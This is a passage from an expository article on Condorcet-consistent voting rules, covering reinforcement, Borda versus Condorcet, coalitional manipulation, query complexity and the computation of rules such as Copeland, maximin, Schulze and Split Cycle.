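Another reply is to require a weaker condition than participation. Positive involvement requires only that an additional voter who ranks the winner first cannot make that winner lose. Maximin satisfies this with any number of candidates, but it can elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest if each loss is small. Holliday proved that no rule can elect every Condorcet winner, never elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, satisfy positive involvement, and also guarantee that one suitable extra ballot can make any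 tied candidate the sole winner. The Borda count meets all of these conditions except the first.

### Two districts that agree

If two districts of a town elect the same person, it would be odd for somebody else to win when all the ballots are counted together. The reinforcement criterion requires that when two separate electorates have winners in common, exactly those candidates win in the combined electorate. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies it.

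Nine voters are enough for an example, which Brandt, Dong and Peters credit to Keyvan Kardel. The northern district has six voters, two each with A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. These votes form two copies of Condorcet's cycle, and the rule has to choose a winner. We can assume it chooses A, since renaming the candidates gives the same example if it chooses B or C. The southern district has two voters with A>C>B and one with C>A>B, so A is the Condorcet winner there.

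| | North | South | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |
| B against C | 4–2 | 0–3 | 4–5 |
| C against A | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |

In the whole town, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 and is the Condorcet winner.

The example does not need a tie in the north. If 5 northerners vote A>B>C, 4 vote B>C>A and 4 vote C>A>B, every candidate loses one pairwise contest, but A loses by the smallest margin, so maximin elects A outright. If 4 southerners vote A>C>B and 3 vote C>A>B, A is the Condorcet winner there. In the combined electorate, C beats each rival by 11 to 9, so maximin elects C.

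Brandt, Dong and Peters showed that the conflict already arises with eight voters, and that a refinement of maximin avoids it up to seven. Changing the details of the rule does not help with larger electorates, since Young had proved in 1975 that, under mild conditions of symmetry and continuity, only positional scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. (Kemeny's rule satisfies a version of it for whole rankings instead of winners.)

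A defender of Condorcet can answer that the two districts never agreed about A and C. Northerners preferred C to A by 4 to 2, and A won there only because of how the rule resolved a cycle that also involved B. The combined count shows a majority for C over A that the separate results did not. Whether this answer is convincing depends on what a district's result means. If it is a judgment on A, two districts that both elect A should also elect A together, but there is less reason to expect this if the result only reports which candidate the rule selected from a set of pairwise contests.

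### Should cyclic ballots cancel out?

The mathematician Donald Saari, who defends the Borda count, holds that a perfectly balanced group of ballots should not affect the result. The six northern ballots are balanced because they put each candidate first twice, second twice and last twice. But if those six voters leave, the Condorcet winner changes from C to A. Under the Borda count, A wins with or without them, by 11 points to C's 10 among all nine voters and by 5 to 4 among the southern three.

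Saari's *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) gives a general account of such conflicts between Borda and Condorcet winners. In the nine-voter election, the margins around the circle are 5 for A over B, −1 for B over C and 1 for C over A. Their average, 5/3, is the cyclic part. Subtracting it from each margin leaves 10/3, −8/3 and −2/3, so A now leads C by 2/3 and C leads B by 8/3. With three candidates, these remaining margins always follow the Borda order, and *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) extends this result to any number of candidates. On this account, C is the Condorcet winner only because the cyclic part, which favors C over A by 5/3, outweighs A's lead of 2/3.

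Saari also holds that two opposite ballots, such as A>B>C and C>B>A, should cancel. According to a SIAM News article of 2000, quoted in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, only the Borda count treats both opposite and cyclic ballots as ties. Cancelling opposite ballots leaves every margin unchanged, so Condorcet's defenders can accept it. But Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) note in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* that one could instead see a pair of opposite ballots as favouring the candidate in the middle over the two polarising ones.

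The argument for cancelling cyclic ballots makes the earlier objection more vivid but gives it little independent support. If the six northerners were the whole electorate, a three-way tie would be the only fair result, but their ballots can still carry information once other people vote. Four of the six prefer C to A, and removing all six ballots removes that majority. Inferring that the ballots make no difference because they produce a tie on their own applies reinforcement, with one district tied between all the candidates. Anyone who rejects reinforcement for winners can therefore reject this inference too.

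### Does a majority vote ignore how much people care?

A pairwise vote counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. *Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022) adds that it treats each pair as a "silo", ignoring what the same ballots show about the other candidates. Defenders of the Borda count use the positions of those other candidates to measure how strongly a voter prefers one member of the pair.

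Maskin makes this argument precise. Suppose 45% of voters rank X>Z>Y and 55% rank Y>X>Z. A majority ranks Y first, so Y is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count, which gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, elects X by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters. Maskin justifies this result by arguing that the first group puts Z between X and Y, which suggests a wide gap between how much they like X and Y. If those voters instead ranked X>Y>Z, the gap would probably be smaller, and Borda would elect Y by 255 to 245. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when a third candidate lies in between, assuming that an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the three candidates.

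The assumption that ranks reveal strength of feeling is hard to maintain when parties choose who runs. Suppose X and Y are the only candidates, and Y leads by 55 to 45. X's party then nominates Z, a slightly less popular copy of X, whom every voter ranks directly below X. The ballots are now exactly Maskin's, and X wins under Borda, although nobody's feelings about X and Y have changed. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) makes this objection with a 54–46 split between two parties, in which the smaller party wins by running a second candidate. The larger party then has to add a second candidate, the smaller one a third, and so on. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the extra nominee doesn't change the result, because Y still beats both X and Z. Inferring strength of feeling from ranks is therefore more reasonable for a fixed list of options, such as policies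 a committee must compare, than for an election with open nominations.

### Which rules can coalitions manipulate?

Voters may also misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable rule for three or more candidates sometimes rewards this. Some rules reward it much more often than others. François Durand compared 20 rules in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), counting an election as manipulable if some group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely.

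The theoretical half uses a model in which a fraction of the voters share one ranking and the rest vote at random. For each rule, Durand found a threshold for that fraction. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible below the threshold and almost never above it, so a lower threshold means a more resistant rule.

| Rule | Condorcet-consistent? | Threshold, 5 candidates | Threshold, 10 candidates |
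|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | No | 0% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | No | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Maximin, Young | Yes | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Dodgson, Kemeny | Yes | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | No | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Black, Copeland | Yes | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Borda | No | 50.0% | 72.7% |

No Condorcet-consistent rule can have a threshold above 25%. Suppose that for any two rivals D and E, more than half of all voters rank X above both. A coalition that wants D to win instead of X contains none of these voters, since they all prefer X to D. It therefore cannot make X lose to either D or E, and X remains the Condorcet winner. In the model, a third of the random voters and all the voters with the shared ranking rank X above both rivals. Together they make up more than half of all voters once the shared fraction exceeds a quarter.

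Durand then tested the rules on two collections of ballots with 3 to 11 candidates. One has 11,215 profiles built from Netflix film ratings, and the other has 10,044 profiles built from 162 political elections collected by FairVote, an American group that promotes ranked ballots. Both totals include several randomly perturbed versions of each original, and Durand filled in missing ranks in the political elections at random. The political elections were much less manipulable overall, but with five candidates the order of the rules was close to the predicted one in both collections. The main exceptions were Bucklin's and Coombs's rules, which are not in the table. Instant-runoff was manipulable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles for every number of candidates, which agrees with the earlier studies reviewed in Durand's *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*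 (2025).

The rule most resistant to strategic voting in these results does not satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which contradicts a simple claim that the criterion protects against such voting. The results also count against Borda, although Saari reports that it is the positional scoring rule least open to successful manipulation. He argues that under Borda fewer elections are close enough for changed ballots to alter the result, which matters most for small groups of strategic voters. Durand's test allows coalitions of any size, and a large one can insincerely rank a strong rival last.

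A rule can satisfy the Condorcet criterion and still resist manipulation well. With three candidates, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise has a threshold of zero, the same as instant-runoff.

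## How much work does it take to find a Condorcet winner?

An election with m candidates has m(m − 1)/2 pairwise contests, but fewer than 2m are enough to find the Condorcet winner or show that there is none. A Condorcet winner must beat every other candidate, so each contest rules out at least one of the two candidates in it.

The number of pairwise comparisons matters most when each one is expensive. Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, gives the example of choosing among drugs, where comparing two may take a clinical trial. Query complexity is the number of comparisons a method needs in the worst case.

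### A knockout and a check

Suppose first that no pair ties. The method has two phases:

1. Run a knockout. Pair off the candidates, drop the loser of each contest, and repeat with the survivors until one is left.
2. Check the survivor against every candidate it has not yet met. If it wins all these contests, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses any of them, there is none.

The method is correct because a Condorcet winner, if there is one, always survives the knockout, and the check then confirms it. If there is none, the survivor loses to some candidate it did not meet in the knockout, and the check finds that defeat. Ties do not change the argument, since a tie rules out both candidates.

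Each contest in the knockout removes one candidate, so m − 1 contests leave one survivor. With 8 candidates, there are 4 contests in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the final. The survivor has met 3 of its 7 rivals and must still be compared with the other 4. The total is 7 + 4 = 11 of the 28 pairs.

When m is not a power of two, a preliminary round can reduce the field to one. The survivor has then won at least ⌊log₂ m⌋ contests (the brackets mean rounding down), and the check covers at most m − 1 − ⌊log₂ m⌋ rivals. The two phases together take at most

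2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2

contests. For 1,000 candidates, that is 1,989 of the 499,500 pairs.

The shape of the knockout slightly affects the total number of comparisons. If each newcomer instead plays the current champion, the last newcomer may win after meeting only one rival. With 8 candidates, the total can then reach 13, with 7 comparisons in the knockout and 6 to check the winner against the remaining rivals. *Searching for Maximum Out-Degree* (2018) gives a bound of fewer than 2m comparisons for knockouts in any order.

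In the eleven-voter test election, A beats B and C beats D in the first round, and A beats C in the final. A has yet to face only D, and D beats A. Four of the six contests are therefore enough to establish that there is no Condorcet winner.

### Why no method can always do better

Balasubramanian, Raman and Srinivasaragavan proved in 1997 that this number is the exact optimum in the worst case, and Procaccia (2008) rediscovered the result in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*. An adversary argument shows why. In this argument, an opponent decides the result of each contest only when somebody looks it up, and tries to make the search as long as possible. By McGarvey's theorem, some profile produces whatever results the opponent chooses, so a method that works for every election must also work for these results.

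The opponent follows two rules. An unbeaten candidate always beats one who has already lost. When two unbeaten candidates meet, the winner is the one who has eliminated fewer candidates so far, where eliminating somebody means handing them their first defeat. (Contests between two beaten candidates can go either way.)

The search cannot stop while two candidates are unbeaten, because either could still be the Condorcet winner. It therefore includes m − 1 eliminations, one for every candidate except the last unbeaten one, Z. The search must also check Z against all m − 1 rivals, because Z could lose any unchecked contest. If Z made k of the eliminations, it needs m − 1 − k more contests, so the total is at least 2(m − 1) − k.

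The opponent's second rule keeps k small. A candidate's credit is the number of candidates in the group made up of itself, everyone it eliminated, everyone they eliminated, and so on. A candidate with no eliminations has a credit of 1. To go from k eliminations to k + 1, a candidate must beat somebody who already has at least k, so the minimum possible credit at least doubles with each elimination. Z's credit is therefore at least 2ᵏ. It cannot exceed m, so k is at most ⌊log₂ m⌋. This gives the same formula as the knockout and check.

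### Finding everyone with the most victories

Copeland's rule elects the candidates with the most pairwise victories, and finding all of them can require checking every contest. Dey proved this with an example in which one unchecked contest decides the result. Suppose seven candidates stand in a circle and each beats the next three clockwise, so that all seven tie with three victories. Suppose also that 20 of the 21 contests have been checked, leaving only the one between U and V. If U beats V, as the pattern suggests, all seven win, but if V beats U, then V has four victories and wins alone. The same construction works for any odd number of candidates m, so no method can be sure of finding the correct winners every time unless it is prepared to check all m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

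Finding just one of Copeland's winners is not much easier in general. *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* (2021) proves a lower bound proportional to ℓm, where ℓ is the number of contests that the winner loses. Showing that nobody has more victories than a candidate with ℓ defeats requires finding at least ℓ defeats for each rival, and each contest supplies only one defeat. Since ℓ can be close to half of m, the bound can reach the order of m². Confirming a Condorcet winner requires only one defeat per rival.

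Finding winners also takes little work when an election nearly has a Condorcet winner. The top cycle is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it, and it has only one member when there is a Condorcet winner. For top cycles of at most a fixed size, Dey found all of Copeland's winners with a number of comparisons proportional to m log m.

### What a quantum computer would change

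A quantum computer can look up many results at once in superposition, but it cannot read them all out. Grover's search algorithm uses this to find one marked item among N with about √N lookups. In *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026), Arora and Kumar worked out how much this helps with elections.

The quantum method for finding Condorcet winners relies on kings. A king is a candidate who, for each rival, beats either that rival or somebody who beats that rival. As *A King for Almost Everyone* (2026) recounts, Landau showed in the 1950s that every tournament has a king. A Condorcet winner is the only king in its election, because nobody beats it. The quantum method first finds a king with about √m lookups, using an earlier algorithm, and then runs Grover's search for somebody who beats it. If the search finds nobody, the king is the Condorcet winner. No quantum method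 can do much better, because checking that one candidate wins all m − 1 of its contests takes on the order of √m lookups.

The table shows how the number of lookups grows with m. The quantum entries for the Condorcet winner and top cycle leave out logarithmic factors, and the quantum methods may err with a small probability.

| What to find | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | m | √m |
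| Top cycle | m² | m |
| One Copeland winner | m² | m^1.5 |
| All Copeland winners | m² | m² |

The last row needs a different argument from the hidden arrow, because Grover's search would find one reversed arrow among m²/2 with about m lookups. Arora and Kumar used elections in which many groups of candidates compete for first place and some groups have one more victory than the rest. Finding all the winners also reveals whether k or k + 1 groups have the extra victory. When k is close to half the number of groups, telling these cases apart takes on the order of m² lookups, even for a quantum computer.

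### Counting from the ballots

In an ordinary election, each contest has to be counted from the ballots. If a computer stores each ballot as a list of names, it may have to read most of the list to see which of two candidates comes first. Storing each candidate's rank on each ballot avoids this search. Converting the ballots takes one pass through the nm entries, and a contest between X and Y then takes one comparison per voter, or n in total.

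The knockout and check together use fewer than 2m contests, so the number of steps is proportional to nm. The ballots contain nm entries, so the search takes only a few times as long as reading them. With 10,000 voters and 100 candidates, the ballots have a million entries, and the search needs at most 192 contests, or 1.92 million comparisons.

Many rules need all the margins. The direct method compares every pair of candidates on every ballot, which takes a number of steps proportional to nm². In the same example, that is 4,950 pairs and 49.5 million comparisons. An ordinary laptop can do this easily, but the gap widens as candidates are added.

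Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021), in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, investigated whether a much faster method exists. They proved that when the numbers of voters and candidates are about equal, computing all the margins is equivalent to computing the dominance product of two square matrices. For every row of the first matrix and every column of the second, the dominance product counts the places where the row's number is at most the column's number.

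Computing margins reduces easily to this problem. Each candidate gets a row in the first table, listing its positions on all the ballots, and a column in the second, listing the same positions minus one half. The count for X's row and Y's column is then the number of voters who rank X above Y, which gives the margin.

The reduction in the other direction shows that a fast method for margins would also be a fast method for dominance products. For example, if a row of the first table is (1, 4) and a column of the second is (2, 3), the count is 1, because 1 is at most 2 but 4 is more than 3. The row becomes a candidate U, the column becomes a candidate V, and each of the two places becomes a voter who ranks lower numbers higher. The first voter, who has U at 1 and V at 2, prefers U, and the second, who has U at 4 and V at 3, prefers V. U therefore gets one vote against V, which equals the count.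 After the numbers are sorted to remove ties, doing this for all the rows and columns turns two tables of size r into an election with r voters and 2r candidates.

When n is about equal to m, the direct method for computing margins takes on the order of m³ steps. Fast matrix multiplication reduces this to about m^2.69, and would reduce it to about m^2.5 if matrix multiplication could be made as fast as is theoretically possible. Nobody has improved on the exponent 2.5 for dominance products in three decades, so researchers believe that no improvement is possible. If they are right, no method can compute all the margins in far fewer than m^2.5 steps, even though the ballots have only about m² entries.

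This bound does not apply to finding a Condorcet winner. With 1,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, the direct method makes about 500 million comparisons to compute all the margins, while the knockout and check makes about 2 million. For Schulze's rule, which compares chains of victories, Sornat and colleagues proved that even testing whether a single candidate wins, starting from the ballots, in much less than m^2.5 steps would mean a breakthrough on a closely related matrix problem.

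### Asking voters only what is needed

No voter can rank thousands of options, such as the statements people submit to an online discussion platform, so the organiser has to decide what to ask each voter.

Questions about two candidates at a time are enough to find a Condorcet winner, or to compute any rule that depends only on the margins. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, proved that this is impossible for plurality. Even exact knowledge of how the electorate ranks every set of m − 1 candidates does not always determine who has the most first places. An example with three candidates and four voters shows the problem:

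| Election | Ballots | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A>B>C, A>B>C, B>A>C, C>B>A | A |
| 2 | A>B>C, B>A>C, B>A>C, C>A>B | B |

In both elections, A and B tie 2 to 2, and each beats C 3 to 1. Pairwise questions therefore have the same answers in both elections, although plurality elects a different candidate in each.

Condorcet's approach suits pairwise questions but not questions about favourites. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, August 2026) studies the case where the organiser can only ask a voter for the next name on their ranking. It compares the number of questions asked with the smallest number that would prove the result to somebody who already knew all the ballots. The competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio between the two. For plurality the best possible ratio is 2, and for the Borda count the paper gives a method whose ratio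 grows no faster than √m. For every Condorcet-consistent rule, the ratio grows in proportion to m.

The proof uses two leading candidates, W and C, and divides the others into two equal groups, X and Y.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| n/2 − 1 | W>C>X>Y |
| 2 | Y>C>W>X |
| 2 | X>C>W>Y |
| n/2 − 5 | X>Y>C>W |
| 2 | X>Y>W>C |

W is the Condorcet winner and beats every rival by n/2 + 1 votes to n/2 − 1. But if the last two voters preferred C to W, C would be the Condorcet winner. Those two voters give the same first m − 2 answers as the n/2 − 5 voters in the row above them, so in the worst case the organiser reaches them last. Nearly half of the electorate must then name every member of X and Y before the contest between W and C is settled.

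With 1,000 voters and 100 candidates, this takes at least 496 × 99 = 49,104 questions. Somebody who already knew which questions to ask could prove the result with fewer than 1,100, by asking 499 voters for their first choice and six voters for most of their ranking.

Real elections are much easier. Shah and Yu tested a simple strategy on more than 7,000 elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The strategy asks voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on, skipping those who have already named all the candidates who can still win. For two Condorcet-consistent rules, Copeland and maximin, the median ratio was close to 2 and did not clearly grow with the number of candidates.

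### Asking only some of the voters

A random sample of voters can replace a full count when the result is not close. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) established how many ballots to sample under many common rules when at least a fixed fraction of the votes would have to change to produce a different winner.

If X's margin over Y is a fraction δ of the electorate, then by a standard inequality, the chance that Y is level or ahead in a random sample of s voters is at most e^(−sδ²/2). Suppose there are ten candidates and the Condorcet winner beats each of the other nine by 55% to 45%, so that δ = 0.1 in every contest. A sample of 1,361 voters then shows all nine victories with a probability of at least 99%, whether the electorate has a hundred thousand people or a hundred million. The required sample grows only with the logarithm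 of the number of candidates.

The margin matters much more, since halving it quadruples the required sample. In Minneapolis in 2021, Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes out of about 8,900 ballots. For the same certainty about that one contest, the formula gives a sample of about two million ballots, so the only practical option is to count every ballot.

### When there are too many candidates to list

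All the methods so far require a list of the candidates. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, January 2026) studies elections with too many candidates to list. In its example, a company's managers vote on how to assign interns to positions. Each candidate is a matching, meaning a complete plan of who goes where. With 20 interns and 20 positions, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to fill every position, which is too many for even one round of the knockout.

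Each voter names an ideal matching and ranks the others by how many pairs they share with it. This keeps the input short, but the number of candidate matchings grows exponentially with the input's size. Boehmer and Dierking proved that deciding whether a given matching M is a Condorcet winner is coNP-complete. If M is not a Condorcet winner, a single matching that ties with M or beats it is enough to show this, but no efficient way to find one is known.

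They first show that it is hard to decide whether some other matching is better than M for every voter. They then add as many new voters as there are old ones, and each new voter prefers M to every other matching. Another matching can then stop M from being the Condorcet winner only if every old voter prefers it to M. A similar construction, in which either M is the Condorcet winner or no matching is, shows that deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is coNP-hard.

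The answer changes if voters only approve or disapprove of each matching, for example by approving any that shares at least one pair with their ideal. The margin between two matchings is the difference in their approval counts, so a matching with the most approvals never loses a contest, and a weak Condorcet winner always exists. But deciding whether any matching reaches a given number of approvals is NP-complete. Deciding whether there is a strict Condorcet winner is still coNP-hard, because it requires checking whether only one matching has the most approvals.

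## Which Condorcet-consistent rules are quick to compute?

Several well-known Condorcet-consistent rules need only the pairwise margins and routine arithmetic. With 100 candidates, a computer can apply any of them in well under a second. In the eleven-voter test election, A beats B and C by 3, B beats C by 3 and D by 1, C beats D by 3, and D beats A by 5. The table gives each rule's winners in this election and how the work grows with the number of candidates, m, once the margins are known.

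| Rule | Winners in the test election | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B | m² |
| Maximin | B, C and D | m² |
| Schulze | B, C and D | m³ or less |
| Split Cycle | B, C and D | m³ |
| Ranked pairs | B, C or D, depending on how one orders equal margins | m⁴ or less for one order |
| Black | A, B and D | m² |
| BallotRank | A or D, depending on a setting | m³ |

Running ranked pairs once is easy, but no fast method is known for listing every candidate who could win when some margins are equal.

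### Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule gives each candidate one point for every rival they beat, and the highest score wins. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) covers different ways of treating ties by giving each candidate in a tied pair α points, where α is between 0 and 1. Llull's system has α = 1. According to *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2007), "Copeland" usually means α = ½ and sometimes α = 0.

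The choice of α can change the result, but only when some pair of candidates ties. Suppose A beats C, while B ties with both A and C. A then scores 1 + α, B scores 2α and C scores α. With α = 1, A and B tie for first place with 2 points each. With α = ½, A wins with 1½ points to B's 1. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses an election with these scores to separate the two systems.

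The rule is Condorcet-consistent for every α, because nobody who has lost a contest can match a Condorcet winner's m − 1 points.

In the test election, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats only D, and D beats only A. A and B tie with scores of 2, while C and D each score 1. Computing the scores takes one pass through the pairwise results.

Copeland's rule often ends in a tie because it ignores the margins. If three candidates form a cycle, each has one victory, even if two of the majorities are landslides and the third is a single vote. With four candidates and no tied pairs, the six victories can be divided 3-2-1-0, 3-1-1-1, 2-2-2-0 or 2-2-1-1. The first two have a Condorcet winner, and the other two have a tie for first place. So with up to four candidates and no tied pairs, Copeland's rule picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. With five candidates, it can pick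 a single winner without a Condorcet winner, for example when the scores are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

Copeland's rule still produces ties when there are many voters. If all rankings of three candidates are equally likely, about 8.8% of very large elections have a cycle, and the rule ties all three candidates in each of them. Under a rule that compares margins, a tie requires two margins to be exactly equal, which becomes less likely as the number of voters grows.

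When no pair of candidates ties, every Copeland winner is a king, meaning that for each rival, it beats either that rival or some candidate who beats that rival. Suppose a Copeland winner X, with s victories, failed this condition for some rival Y. Then Y would beat X and all s candidates whom X beats. That would give Y at least s + 1 victories, which is impossible because no candidate has more victories than a Copeland winner. So if a majority prefers Y to X, X's supporters can always point to a candidate who beats Y and loses to X.

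The set of kings is also known as the uncovered set, and *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) defines it in both ways. In the test election the kings are A, B and D. C is not a king because it needs three steps to reach B, through D and A, although it is among the winners under three of the rules in the table. Being a king is a weak distinction, because in some elections every candidate is one.

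### Can a knockout replace the full count?

Copeland's rule ranks candidates as a round robin does in sport, by comparing every pair. A knockout always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and it needs only 63 contests for 64 candidates instead of 2,016. For elections without a Condorcet winner, *Single-Elimination Brackets Fail to Approximate Copeland Winner* (Hulett, 2019) compares how many rivals the knockout's winner beats with how many a Copeland winner beats.

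In a knockout tournament with 64 candidates, the winner has to beat only six opponents, one per round. With an unlucky draw, this winner may lose to the other 57 in head-to-head comparisons. Another candidate may have 62 victories, losing only to the winner.

Drawing the knockout bracket at random does little to solve the problem. A candidate picked uniformly at random has, on average, at least half the Copeland winner's score, because the average candidate wins half of its contests and the Copeland winner can at most win all of them. Hulett proved that a randomly drawn knockout has a worse guarantee, which falls towards zero as the number of candidates m grows, in proportion to 2^(−√(log m)) up to a constant factor in the exponent.

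The proof uses fields of strong, mediocre and weak candidates. Such a field can make the knockout choose a poor winner if the strong beat the mediocre, the mediocre beat the weak, and the weak beat the strong. Suppose nearly everyone is mediocre. In the early rounds, the strong candidates eliminate the mediocre ones until they fill most of the bracket. The few surviving weak candidates then meet mostly strong opponents and beat them. A weak candidate wins the knockout, although it would lose to almost everyone in the original field.

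These are worst cases, and real preferences rarely look like them. But every Copeland winner would win under some draw, so whoever arranges the bracket can have a lot of influence when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Maximin

Maximin, also called minimax or the Simpson-Kramer method, elects the candidate whose worst margin is highest. Finding the winners takes one pass through the table of margins. In the test election, B, C and D tie with a worst margin of −3. A, one of the two Copeland winners, is the only candidate who loses, with a worst margin of −5.

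Maximin scores each candidate only by their worst head-to-head result, so it can elect a candidate who loses every contest. Suppose nine voters rank A, B, C and X. Three rank the first three candidates A>B>C, three B>C>A and three C>A>B. Four of the nine put X above all the others, and five put X below them all. A, B and C each lose one contest by 6 votes to 3. X loses all three of its contests, but only by 5 to 4, so maximin elects X.

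*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists three objections to maximin as reasons to replace it, and this election illustrates all three. J. H. Smith objected in 1973 that maximin can elect a candidate from outside the top cycle, as it does here. Nicolaus Tideman objected in 1987 that adding similar candidates (clones) can change who wins. Here every voter ranks A, B and C next to each other, and A would beat X by 5 to 4 if only those two ran, but X wins once B and C join. Saari objected in 1994 that maximin can elect the same candidate when every ballot is reversed. With these nine ballots reversed, X beats everyone by 5 to 4 and is the Condorcet winner, so maximin picks X as both the best candidate and the worst.

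### Schulze's rule

Markus Schulze proposed a rule in 1997 that avoids all three problems by comparing chains of victories. A path from X to Y is a chain of candidates, starting with X and ending with Y, in which each candidate beats the next. The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it, and S(X,Y) is the strength of the strongest path from X to Y, or zero if there is none. X is a winner if S(X,Y) is at least S(Y,X) for every rival Y.

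In the test election, B beats D by only 1, but the path from B through C to D has two margins of 3, so S(B,D) is 3. The path from D through A to B also has strength 3, so B and D tie. The only pair that doesn't tie is A and D. D beats A directly by 5, and no path from A to D is stronger than 3, which rules out A and leaves B, C and D.

A Condorcet winner is always the only winner, since it has an arrow to every rival and no arrow leads back to it. There is also always at least one winner, because the comparison of path strengths cannot form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y and Y beats Z, but X does not beat Z. Let k be the smaller of S(X,Y) and S(Y,Z). Joining the two paths shows that S(X,Z) is at least k, and since X does not beat Z, S(Z,X) is at least k too. Paths of strength at least k therefore lead from X to Y to Z and back to X, so S(Y,X) and S(Z,Y) are also at least k. This is a contradiction,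 because k equals S(X,Y) or S(Y,Z), and each of these is larger than its reverse.

The standard way to find the strengths starts with the direct victories and allows one more candidate as an intermediate stop at a time. For each new stop, the computer checks every pair to see whether going through that stop gives a stronger path than the best one so far. In the test election, allowing stops at A gives D a path of strength 3 to both B and C. Allowing B as well gives A a path of strength 1 to D, and then allowing C gives A a stronger path to D, of strength 3. With m candidates, the computer checks about m² pairs for each new stop, so it takes about m³ steps in total, or a million for 100 candidates.

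Sornat and colleagues found a much faster method for large m in 2021. It finds a winner without working out all the path strengths:

1. Draw arrows in both directions between every two candidates, with a negative weight for the loser's arrow. Everyone can now reach everyone.
2. Delete the arrows one at a time, starting with the weakest, and keep track of a group of candidates who can all still reach one another.
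3. When deleting the arrow from U to V splits the group, continue with the part that contains V.

The last step is safe because the members of V's part can still reach the rest of the old group using only arrows at least as strong as the one just deleted, but the rest cannot reach them. Any candidate who wins within V's part therefore also wins against the others. When no arrows remain, the group contains one candidate, who is a Schulze winner.

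The expected number of steps is at most proportional to m² log⁴ m, close to the m² entries in the table of margins. No method can do much better, since it has to read the table. The gain is mainly theoretical, however. If all constant factors are equal and the logarithm is to base 2, log⁴ m is larger than m for any realistic number of candidates and equals it at m = 65,536. Building the table from the ballots can also take longer than either method.

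### Eliminating the weakest victories

Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, build on Condorcet's 1785 suggestion to discard the majority decisions with the least support when majority decisions contradict one another. Their method represents these decisions as arrows between candidates and deletes all the weakest arrows at once. It then splits the remaining candidates into groups whose members can all reach one another along the arrows, and removes every group that an arrow enters from outside. It repeats these two steps until no arrows are left, and the remaining candidates are exactly the Schulze winners.

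In the test election, the weakest arrow runs from B to D, with a margin of 1. Deleting it leaves the cycle from A through B, C and D back to A, which still connects all four candidates, so nobody drops out. The next step deletes all four arrows with a margin of 3, leaving only the one from D to A. A drops out, and B, C and D remain.

Sornat and colleagues' method for finding all Schulze winners deletes arrows in almost the same way as the new method and has a better time bound. The simple version of the new method takes about m³ log m steps, and a more elaborate one about m^2.67. The new method adds a link between Schulze's rule and Condorcet's text, and an easy proof of some properties. For example, a candidate who loses every contest drops out at the start, so removing that candidate from the ballot never changes the Schulze winners.

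### Who uses Schulze's rule

Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system, adopted Schulze's rule in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. Gentoo, a similar project, adopted it in May 2005. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the rule to elect its board of trustees in 2008, 2009 and 2011.

Schulze counts more than 200 organisations with over four million members as users of his rule in October 2026, more than for all other Condorcet-consistent rules combined. His count is generous. It includes the Association for Computing Machinery and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which have about 600,000 members between them, partly because software they use to manage conference reviews applies the rule. Most of the other users are also private bodies, such as student unions, software projects and small parties.

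Schulze's rule and maximin seldom produce different results. In random simulations from 2009 that Schulze cites, the two gave the same result in almost 99% of cases.

### Split Cycle

Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit proposed Split Cycle as a more cautious way to resolve cycles. It discards the weakest victory in each majority cycle, or all of the weakest if several tie, and every candidate with no remaining defeats wins.

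The test election has three cycles. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, the weakest victory is B's over D. In the cycle of A, C and D, A's victory over C and C's over D tie for weakest. In the cycle of all four candidates, the weakest victories include A's over B and B's over C. Removing the weakest victories in each cycle leaves only D's victory over A, so B, C and D are undefeated.

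Finding which victories count does not require listing an election's cycles, which can be enormously numerous. Y's victory over X does not count if there is a path from X back to Y in which every margin is at least as large as Y's margin over X (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*, 2026). The strongest paths from Schulze's rule therefore show which victories count for all pairs, in about m³ steps.

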